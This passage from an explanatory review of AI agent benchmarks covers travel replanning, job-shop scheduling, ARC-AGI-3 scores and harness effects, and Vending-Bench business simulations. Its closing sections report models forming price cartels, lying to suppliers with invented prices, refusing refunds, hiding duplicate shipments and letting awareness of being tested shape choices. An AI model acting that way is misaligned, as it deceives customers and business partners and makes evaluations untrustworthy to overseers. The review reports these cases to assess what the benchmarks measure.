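The conventional methods in the lower four rows were untuned and ran for only about 20 minutes each, whereas the antenna solver had needed about 20 hours. In a later revision of the study, renamed *AstroAgentBench*, agents score near or above the solver references on several kinds of task, but well below them on regional coverage and stereo imaging, where the original agents had seemed to be ahead. That original lead probably owed much to weak baselines.

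The agents' mistakes in the first version are still informative. To link two distant ground stations, nearly all looked for a single satellite in view of both, which the curvature of the Earth usually rules out. When one model found no such satellite, it concluded that the task was impossible. Only Kat Coder Pro found the solution, which is to relay the signal through a chain of satellites, and it did so in only two of five cases.

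When photographing a region, agents placed image strips immediately, without checking which way the satellites fly. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered none of the area this way. When the researchers made it plan before acting and hinted that it should think about dividing up the region, it worked out that the strips should run north to south and covered 8%. It still did not look up the actual flight paths. Agents also had storage problems because they kept taking pictures without scheduling time to send them to the ground. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 research papers on antenna scheduling often made its results worse when it skimmed them, and helped only when it had to plan first.

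The model therefore had relevant knowledge but did not use it until something made it stop and plan. In the depot example, it would be like a dispatcher who sends van 1 off at once and later remembers the road through E.

### When the plan breaks

REALM-Bench includes several scenarios in which conditions change after a plan is made. In one, a father learns at 10 am that his flight to Boston will land at 4 pm instead of 1 pm. Geng and Chang say that existing language-model systems start adjusting the family's dinner plans only at 1 pm, three hours late. However, the ride-sharing distances they report come from initial plans, so they don't measure how much worse the models were at replanning.

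In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured revision directly by cancelling a flight, a hotel or a sight in travel itineraries that a customer had already accepted. A valid revision existed in 375 cases, and in 125 the loss of a required hotel made the request impossible.

The study compared three approaches. In the first, a language model extracted the requirements and a solver planned the trip again from scratch. In the second, a conventional repair program changed the old plan without a language model. In the third, a language model edited the old plan directly. The table gives percentages, except for the number of changes.

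| Approach | Model | Repaired | Recognised as impossible | Changes per repair | Share of plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver replans | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.0 | 100 | 6.6 | 65 |
| Solver replans | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.1 | 68.0 | 6.6 | 65 |
| Solver replans | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 88.5 | 98.4 | 6.6 | 65 |
| Repair program | none | 95.7 | 100 | 1.0 | 93 |
| Model edits | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.7 | 100 | 1.0 | 93 |
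| Model edits | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.8 | 100 | 1.0 | 92 |
| Model edits | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 73.3 | 48.0 | 1.0 | 92 |

Models that edited the plan themselves repaired fewer itineraries than the repair program but changed just as little of the original plan. Replanning from scratch succeeded about as often as the repair program but replaced roughly a third of the arrangements, many of which were still fine. The solver had no instruction to preserve existing arrangements.

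Repairing a plan can be easier than making one because a single change is often enough. In DeepPlanning, models failed mostly at fitting many parts together, and most of those parts still fit after a single cancellation. GPT-4 also did better at replanning than at planning from scratch in PlanBench. But Yuan and colleagues tested only revision, and no study here tests the same models on both making and revising plans for the same tasks. They also used small, fast models with little room for extended reasoning, and their harness told the models exactly what had been cancelled, whereas a dispatcher may have to notice a cancellation without being told.

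Language models look less impressive at scheduling workshops where conditions keep changing. *DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) simulated job shops in which orders arrive, machines break down and due dates move. It compared ten language models, which chose each next step, with 24 simple dispatch rules, such as starting the shortest operation first. The models' schedules were on average 1.0–1.9% longer than the best one found for each problem, compared with 1.1% for the best single rule and 51.5% for the worst. The models did about as well as a sensible rule and much better than the worst ones, but they cost far more to run. Most of the models were small, and this comparison asked them for direct answers, so it shows little about strong reasoning models.

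Cao and colleagues also report that models did worse with full information about the workshop (1.7%) than with a short summary (0.7%). The 1.7% figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the median problem showed almost no difference, so a few bad runs could explain most of the gap.

A language model may be more useful in such a workshop for predicting what is coming. In *LLM-Based Exogenous World Modeling for Dynamic Scheduling* (2026), the model forecasts which orders will arrive, and a fixed planning program schedules around the forecast. Compared with the best dispatch rule, this cut lateness, weighted by each order's importance, by 5.8–20.7% in ordinary job shops and by 21.9–46.3% where an operation can run on more than one machine. Each run needed only a handful of calls to the model. The depot could likewise use a model at minute 20 to estimate how many other drivers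 will take the road through E, while a route program works out how that affects the clinic.

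## Games whose rules must be discovered by playing

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games whose rules a model has to learn by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs tests and competitions for AI systems, released it in March 2026. In trip planning, by contrast, a model can look up facts such as a museum's opening hours, and in Blocksworld it knows from the start what each move does.

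According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move, or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win. In the textbook's terms, the player has the list of actions A but must work out the transition function γ and the goal states.

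In the game LS20, for instance, the player carries a symbol around a map and has to change it until it matches a target (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Schema*). Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour. Moving uses up energy, and each refuelling station works only once. The player has to infer all of this from how the grid changes.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is deliberately easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and close resemblance to existing games, so knowing other games should help little. They also ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, to make sure nobody could pass a level after the first by luck. Most games take people a few minutes.

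### Scoring by the number of actions

The score, called relative human action efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number that first-time human players needed. For one level it is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps only a quarter of the credit. An agent that takes ten times as many keeps 1%. Later levels count for more, with level 1 weighted 1, level 2 weighted 2 and so on.

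In an invented game, an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, struggles on the fourth and gets stuck on the fifth.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 60 | not reached | 0 |

The weighted total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 = 7 out of a possible 21, so the agent scores 33%. The final score is the average across all games, and an agent that matches the baseline on every level gets 100%.

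Only actions in the game affect the score, so an agent can reason for an hour or run a thousand simulations before pressing a key without penalty. A failed attempt does count against the agent, because all its moves count as actions. Restarting the level also counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes.

The baseline was at first the second-best human player's action count, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the minimum number of actions, however well the player did afterwards. The foundation now uses a figure close to the median player's. A typical person still scores well below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored about 48% on the public games, since people lose credit on levels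 where they take more actions than the baseline.

### From half a percent to a hundred

Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation tests commercial models on a hidden, semi-private set, and its competition on the website Kaggle also uses hidden games. Scores on different sets aren't comparable. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set with the same harness.

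The table shows semi-private scores, in percent. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
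| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) reports the standard-harness figures for the last three models in *ARC Prize 2026*, from results the foundation released on 4 December. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that doesn't name the harness. It is probably an adapter score, like the list's entries for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2.

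The same list has scores for ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples and applies it once. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on it in the same month that it scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%. The harness may account for some of the 70-point gap between those two models on ARC-AGI-3. Still, how well these models inferred a rule from examples chosen for them was a poor guide to how well they found rules by experiment.

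Entrants in the Kaggle competition must run their systems offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100% according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. The system in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours. It uses an open model to test guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions, and it keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts.

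### What the model gets to remember

In July, OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

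The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 frames fit. A hard level can take hundreds of actions, and by then the model no longer had access to the start of the level.

OpenAI changed both settings. The new harness kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the conversation when it gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It also spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies.

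The foundation's tests of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set show how memory interacts with the amount of reasoning. The dollar figures are the cost of running the whole set.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

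With the standard harness, more reasoning per move raised the score by 24 points and nearly halved the cost, because the model finished games in fewer moves. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference to the score, though the score was already close to 100% and had little room to improve. Extra reasoning likely helped more in the standard harness because the model used much of it to recover what it had already worked out.

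These results make it more likely that GPT-5 failed Schepanowski and Ling's step-by-step sliding-tile test partly because the harness saved no notes.

### Writing the rules down as a program

Notes in ordinary language can be vague, and an agent may not notice when they contradict what it has seen. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, instead has the model write its understanding of a game as a program that predicts the next frame from the current frame and an action.

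The harness uses this program in three ways. It replays every past move and reports each one the program gets wrong, so the model can correct its rules. It also searches inside the program, without using moves in the game, for a sequence of actions that reaches a target the model has chosen. The target can be a win or a situation that would settle an uncertainty about the rules. Finally, it carries out the sequence one action at a time and stops as soon as the real frame differs from the prediction.

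Four published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the public set show how much the harness can change.

| Harness | Score on the public set |
|---|---|
| Official, with reasoning discarded | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and old context compacted | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with files for notes and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

Claude Fable 5 rose from 58.7% in its own coding harness to 99.2% in Schema, where it used 57% as many actions as the human baseline over all 183 levels. These games are public, so developers can study them while building a harness. An earlier figure of 98.98% is even weaker evidence. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that they used a stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*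 lists Tycho, another system with a program-writing component, at 100% on the public set, but the foundation doesn't verify such entries.

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema to see which ones mattered. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check of the rules against past moves | 62.3% |
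| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules written as prose | 58.8% |
| No stop when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

Removing the stop caused the largest loss. In one level of LS20, the agent without it assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. It made 42 more moves after the first sign that it was wrong, went back to a spent station and ran out of energy. Over the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a failed prediction within the same plan.

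Search helped even when the rules were right. In a later level of LS20, the agent without search had a program that matched all 252 moves made so far, but it planned its route by hand and took 233 actions, while the complete version took 65.

Zeng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench, a set of 21 public text games with hidden rules and few lives. In one game, the player asks whether strings of symbols fit a secret rule and then has to classify new strings, losing a life for each mistake. At medium reasoning effort, the model won 11 games and lost 96 lives with a basic harness, and won 19 games and lost 34 lives with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 games with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema.

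### Does the harness reveal the skill or supply it?

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argues that if the same model scores 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, the extra 37 points come from the software. On this view, models can be compared fairly only in a common setup. On the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points, although their adapter scores are nearly equal.

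OpenAI argues that its models can do more than the standard setup shows. The models learned to work with their reasoning kept in the conversation, which is how ChatGPT and Codex run them. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, agrees with much of this. The Decoder quotes him as saying that general settings are fair if they were not built for ARC-AGI-3 and all customers can use them. He says different settings may put providers on unequal terms, but finds that acceptable as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported.

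Separating the kinds of help resolves much of the disagreement. Kept reasoning contains only what the model wrote, and compaction only shortens it. Human players also remember why they made their last move. The adapter doesn't search for a plan or check one, so the 99.9% counts as success by the model's own reasoning. Schema's result is a mixed case, because the model discovers the rules and writes them down, but a search program often finds the moves. Without that program, the score on the hard games fell by about 14 points.

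The harness also can't explain the progress between models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the foundation's standard setup in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

Another dispute is whether the games test planning at all. The foundation says it designed them to be hard to reason about and easy to see. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception determines the scores, because models receive each picture as a long list of numbers. This is plausible, since models miscounted squares in Monti and colleagues' corridor tests. But OpenAI tripled a score by changing what the model remembered while still presenting the frames as text, so perception can't have been the only thing limiting that score.

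A more troubling doubt is whether the models were trained on similar games. The foundation's technical paper argues that reasoning models, unlike humans, do well only in fields where they have broad knowledge and exact feedback in training. If so, games built to resemble nothing else should have stayed hard, so a score of 99.9% on hidden games is strong evidence against the claim. But the foundation also suspects that developers had trained models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC tests, because Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning when the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the tests. The 25 public games had been available for five months when GPT-6 came out, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI trained it on games like them. Such practice could still help with the hidden games, even though memorising answers would not.

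### Asking questions and reading opponents

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can decide what information to seek. One task uses situation puzzles, short stories that seem to make no sense until the reader learns a hidden fact. The model has 20 turns, and in each it can ask a yes-or-no question or propose an explanation. Another language model, which knows the answer, replies "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant".

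None of the six models solved any of the 46 puzzles without asking questions, so the stories alone don't reveal the answers. When allowed to ask questions, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30.4%, GPT-5-mini 17.4% and Qwen3-Max 4.3%. A good question splits the remaining explanations roughly in half, so 19 such questions could in theory identify one explanation among half a million. However, the models were small or are now old, and the study has no human scores for comparison.

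Feedback helped less in a task about web pages. The model saw a vague description of a page and had 20 rounds to write code for it, asking one yes-or-no question per round about how its version differed from the target. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 54.6 with a single round to 57.6 with all 20. Kimi K2's rose only from 48.9 to 49.0, although it had nearly the same feedback budget as the other models.

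In a mathematics task, models could ask the judge whether an intermediate claim was right. Yue and colleagues compared this with repeated independent attempts that used about the same amount of text, and concluded that testing models only with repeated attempts underestimates what they can do. The comparison raises the harness question again, because the judge holds the full solution and each answer gives the model information it would otherwise have had to work out.

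Two other tasks involve opponents. In Texas Hold'em poker, the model sees its own cards, the shared cards and recent bets, and its score is the money it has won over many hands. In the trust game, two models simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. After each round the game continues with probability δ, so neither player knows which round will be the last.

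The best choice depends on the other player. If the partner cooperates until betrayed and never again afterwards, steady cooperation earns 2/(1 − δ) points on average and betrayal in the first round earns 3, so cooperation is better whenever δ is above one third. With δ = 0.9, steady cooperation earns 20 points on average. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating loses a point every round. The model has to find out which kind of partner it has during rounds that already count toward its score.

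Yue and colleagues scored the trust game by having the models play one another. This ranks the six models, but each score depends on the other models, so a weak player can score well against weaker ones.

### Long adventures with known rules

Role-playing games test a different skill, keeping a long chain of preparations in order. *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) has a world of 70 places, 25 kinds of monster and 208 items. A typical task is to defeat a certain monster. The model has to calculate which equipment would win the fight, find out what each item is made of, gather or win the materials, and make the items in the right order. Some versions add items that look useful but need an ingredient that doesn't exist.

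HeroBench includes its rules in the prompt, and the model writes the whole plan in advance as a program, so the benchmark doesn't test interactive planning. Its tasks are closer to the competition tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, with arithmetic added. On a subset of 180 of the 844 tasks, Grok 4 solved 91.7%, GPT-5 83.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 62.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.2% without extended reasoning and 44.4% with it.

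Models often completed part of a task without finishing it. GPT-4.1 scored 73.7 out of 100 for intermediate progress but finished only 31.7% of tasks. As with travel plans, a model can get most of the parts right and still fail, for example by losing a fight because the hero lacks a helmet.

Commercial games are longer, and the model plays them step by step. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, an adventure that takes people dozens of hours, with a harness that showed it only images of the screen, and that it beat the card game Slay the Spire by operating a computer. FireRed is a 2004 remake of a 1996 game, and players have written many guides to it. Anokhin and colleagues avoided famous games because a model may have read about their mechanics during training. The FireRed run therefore shows that a model can pursue a goal through a very long series of observations and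 actions, but it is little evidence of how well the model discovers rules.

GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, beat one of the randomised daily challenges in Slay the Spire 2. This is better evidence of adaptation, because the game came out after the model's training data ended. However, the model could still have known the first game well, and one success is not enough to estimate a success rate. These runs also did not compare the model's number of actions with a person's, the measure on which it did so badly in ARC-AGI-3.

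### How far the games resemble a depot

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as demands that real-world tasks also make. The games do resemble such tasks in some respects. An agent in LS20 has limited energy, uses actions to learn things, and has to drop its plan when the world doesn't behave as expected, as the dispatcher must at minute 20.

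But in ARC-AGI-3, nothing in the grid changes until the player acts, so a model could take an hour over each move and still score 100%. Van 1 has five minutes to spare at B, and the model's thinking time reduces that margin.

A player who fails a level can also restart it, though this takes extra actions. The dispatcher could send van 1 down the road from B to E to find out whether it is open, but if it is closed, the clinic's parcel will probably be late, and the dispatcher cannot start over.

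Schema's check against past moves would also be hard to copy. It rejects a set of rules if even one past move contradicts them, which works when the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. In the depot example, drivers' messages about open roads are right about nine times in ten. The rule "if the driver reports moving traffic, the road is open" would fail the check even though it is worth using. A program for the depot would have to predict probabilities, and it would need many more observations to tell whether its errors came from a slightly wrong rule or from chance.

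These games also differ from the dispatcher's problem in what is hidden. The dispatcher already knows how vans, roads and closing times work but lacks facts about today, such as how many other drivers are heading for E and whether the receptionist will wait. Poker and the trust game are closer to the dispatcher's problem, since their rules are public and the uncertainty lies in the cards and the other players. Reasoning models have had their clearest success in games where the only hidden things are fixed rules that careful experiments can uncover.

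## Running a simulated business for a year

Conditions in a shop change while its manager thinks, unlike in an ARC-AGI-3 game. The manager has to pay rent every day, deal with suppliers who want to charge as much as they can, and serve customers whose preferences change with the weather. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems and runs real vending machines with them, built a simulated vending business to test how well models handle these conditions over months.

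### The 2025 original

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave a model $500 and a simulated twelve-slot vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model searched the web for wholesalers, ordered stock by email, waited for deliveries, set prices and collected the takings. A second language model did the physical jobs, such as filling the machine, on the first model's instructions. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages. The first model's context held only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could store older information in notes and databases.

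Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, averaged $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. o3-mini, the only reasoning model tested, averaged $907. One person, who played for five hours without knowing the task beforehand, reached $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, and every model had runs that went off course and rarely recovered.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the model assumed that an order had arrived before it had, and told its helper to stock goods that weren't there. Checking the storage inventory would have revealed the mistake. That mistake led to others. The model misread the bankruptcy rule, sent urgent emails to executives who didn't exist and announced that the business was closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of the account, it tried to contact the FBI.

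In other failed runs, o3-mini did nothing for long periods except wait for the next day, while the daily fee reduced its balance. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a model broke down and when its memory filled up, so lost history doesn't seem to be the main cause.

### How Vending-Bench 2 works

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, keeps the $500 and the daily fee but lasts a full simulated year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row.

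The model first looks for suppliers and asks for prices. Some suppliers are honest but bargain hard, while others quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing a deal. After the model pays, the order arrives at a storage unit, sometimes late, and the model moves stock from there to the machine. Sales depend on price, day of the week, season and weather. Card payments reach the account within a day, but the model has to collect cash from the machine. Customers may write to demand refunds, and a trusted supplier may go out of business, so the model may have to change its plans.

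Andon Labs tells the model in the prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. The 2025 test also counted unsold stock. Only one of the ten original runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash.

The new harness includes better tools for notes and reminders. These matter because the harness trims the model's history at about 69,000 tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark. The simulation also charges the model for the text it writes, so longer reasoning costs more.

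### Scores, spread and cost

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models to the list. In mid-November, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported two newer entries, Gemini 4 Carbon in first place and Claude Fable 5.2 in twelfth. Each balance is the average of five or six runs.

| Model | Final balance | Published spread | Model fees per run |
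|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – | $476 |

The certainty of the ranking depends on what the spread measures. If the spread is the standard deviation of single runs, GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is about four times the lead's standard error. If it is the standard error of the average, the lead is less than twice its standard error. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are tied either way.

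GPT-6 Sol's balance was 93% of Astra's, and its fees were about an eighth as high. If the simulated dollars were real, Astra would still have more left after fees ($14,705 versus $14,324), but that difference is much smaller than the spread in results.

All of these models made money, and most made many times what they started with. A year of profitable trading with changing suppliers is good evidence that current models can keep a plan going and revise it. It is harder to say whether they do the job well, because a dollar balance has no natural maximum.

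### Where the $63,000 comes from

When Andon Labs launched the test in late 2025, it estimated what a good strategy could earn. It started from the most profitable product any model had found in the first runs, family-size bags of Doritos. It assumed that a good player could negotiate suppliers down to half price and use the first 60 days of sales to work out the best selection for the machine. That gives a profit of $206 a day for the remaining 302 days, or $62,212 in total, which Andon Labs reports as roughly $63,000.

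The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged $5,478, less than a tenth of the estimate. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is about a quarter of the estimate, and its profit averaged about $44 a day over the year.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, goes further than the evidence when it describes this as a small fraction of skilled-human performance, because the $63,000 is a calculation and not the result of a person playing the simulation. The half-price assumption is based on people's success at bargaining with the language models that run Andon Labs' real machines, and the simulated suppliers may be harder to bargain with. The estimate could also be too low. Some of the real machines sell tungsten cubes for $500, and a player who could trick the simulated suppliers, which are also language models, might get stock for free. The calculation therefore shows that there is a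 lot of room above the current scores, but the ratio is not a percentage of human skill.

### Buying well matters more than pricing well

According to Andon Labs, the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices, some by bargaining persistently and others by looking for a better supplier. Gemini 3 Pro preferred to find a cheap supplier at the start. GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, then learned that the firm had gone out of business. It also bought soda at $2.40 a can.

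The sales equations help to explain why purchase prices matter so much. Vending-Bench 2 uses the same ones as the original, in which each product has a base level of sales b, a reference price p₀ and a price elasticity e, which measures how strongly sales react to price. In simple form, daily sales are

S = b × (1 + e × (p − p₀) / p₀)

where p is the price the model sets. The simulator then adjusts the figure for weekday, month, weather and the variety of products, and adds random noise.

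Suppose a drink has b = 10, p₀ = $2.50 and e = −2. The table shows the most profitable price for three purchase costs, compared with charging the reference price.

| Cost per can | Best price | Daily profit at best price | Daily profit at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $2.88 | $6.12 | $5.00 |
| $1.40 | $2.58 | $11.04 | $11.00 |
| $1.00 | $2.38 | $15.12 | $15.00 |

Halving the cost of stock more than doubles the profit, while finding the best selling price adds little unless the stock is expensive. With these numbers, a model that can't do the algebra but keeps asking for a discount will earn more than one that optimises its prices but accepts the first quote.

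Andon Labs thinks analysis is the skill most models still lack. A good player would use the early weeks to learn which products and combinations sell, then stock the machine accordingly. This resembles the search for hidden rules in ARC-AGI-3, except that sales figures are noisy and the weather changes at the same time as everything else.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with a rule-based stock-control program doing the same job, a comparison that Andon Labs' test lacks. In its simulator, one model runs 20 machines in factories, offices, campuses and other places for 180 days. The machines share one warehouse, orders take three days to arrive, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. Four of the five models tested, all at their highest reasoning setting, earned less than the rule-based program. The five included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol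 but not the leaders on Andon Labs' list.

The models struggled to choose actions they could carry out, to manage stock they had already committed to, and to turn feedback into better rules. Some improved one measure, such as how full the shelves were, but lost the gain to restocking and storage costs. This suggests that a model can run a single machine profitably and still be a poor choice for a fleet that a simple program could manage.

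### Why a newer model can earn less

Claude Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than the older Opus 5. Some of this gap may be due to chance, since it is smaller than the spread published for Opus 5 alone.

Better behaviour may also explain lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that earned less than its predecessor, but testers found none of the deceptive behaviour of earlier Claude models in its runs. Anthropic's account of Opus 4.8 adds that it coped badly with adversarial agents, so honesty may not be why it earned less. The explanation fits Opus 5.5 even less well. That model stopped joining price cartels, but a model running alone has nobody to form a cartel with, and it still lied to suppliers.

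Claude Fable 5.2 leads the other models on the standard harness of ARC-AGI-3 but came twelfth here. 新智元 reports, citing a post by Andon Labs, that the model knew it was in a test and recalled the paper's description of the sales equations. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It bargained weakly, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more than others for the same goods. Memory problems also hurt its performance. Andon Labs thinks its reluctance to take risks only partly explains the low score.

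In the soda example, paying 40% more than $1.00 cuts the daily profit by 27%. The actual gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon is 42%, so higher purchase prices could plausibly explain much of it, but not all.

Models also suspect that they are being tested in settings other than vending simulations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released together with Fable 5.2. In 43% of its behavioural audits, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. A business simulation measures a model's planning only if the model tries to do well, and this becomes harder to assume as models get better at recognising tests.

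### Competitors, cartels and false quotes

Vending-Bench Arena puts several models at the same location, each with its own vending machine. They can email one another, trade and cooperate, but each has its own score. A profile of the company, *Andon Labs*, describes a prompt for one such test that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown.

In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. It averaged $10,530, while the other two finished within $200 of each other at about $8,000. All three earned less than they had when playing alone.

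Models often tried to fix prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol suggesting a minimum price to its rivals and soon selling below it. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Newer models have not always behaved better, however. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) calls Claude Fable 5 a step back from Opus 4.8.

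Models also deceive suppliers when they play alone. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. By this standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda. It was paying $1.35, and its current supplier had just refused to lower the price to $1.00. The rival matched the false price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and sent the results to a new supplier as its old distributor's price list.

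Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and continued selling stock it had promised to withdraw. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the earlier model Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its winning strategies. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds over six full Arena games.

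### What a bank balance leaves out

Suppose two models buy, price and restock identically, but one pays the $400 in refunds it owes customers while the other ignores every complaint. Unless the simulated customers stay away as a result, the second finishes $400 ahead without having planned any better. The false quote for soda gives a similar advantage. At 35 cents a can, it would be worth $1,050 over 3,000 cans, which is most of the $1,302 gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

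Vending-Bench 2 lets the model lie and refuse refunds, and the score doesn't penalize either. A model can therefore take bad steps and still end with a good balance, just as a plan with an illegal step can pass a test that checks only the end result.

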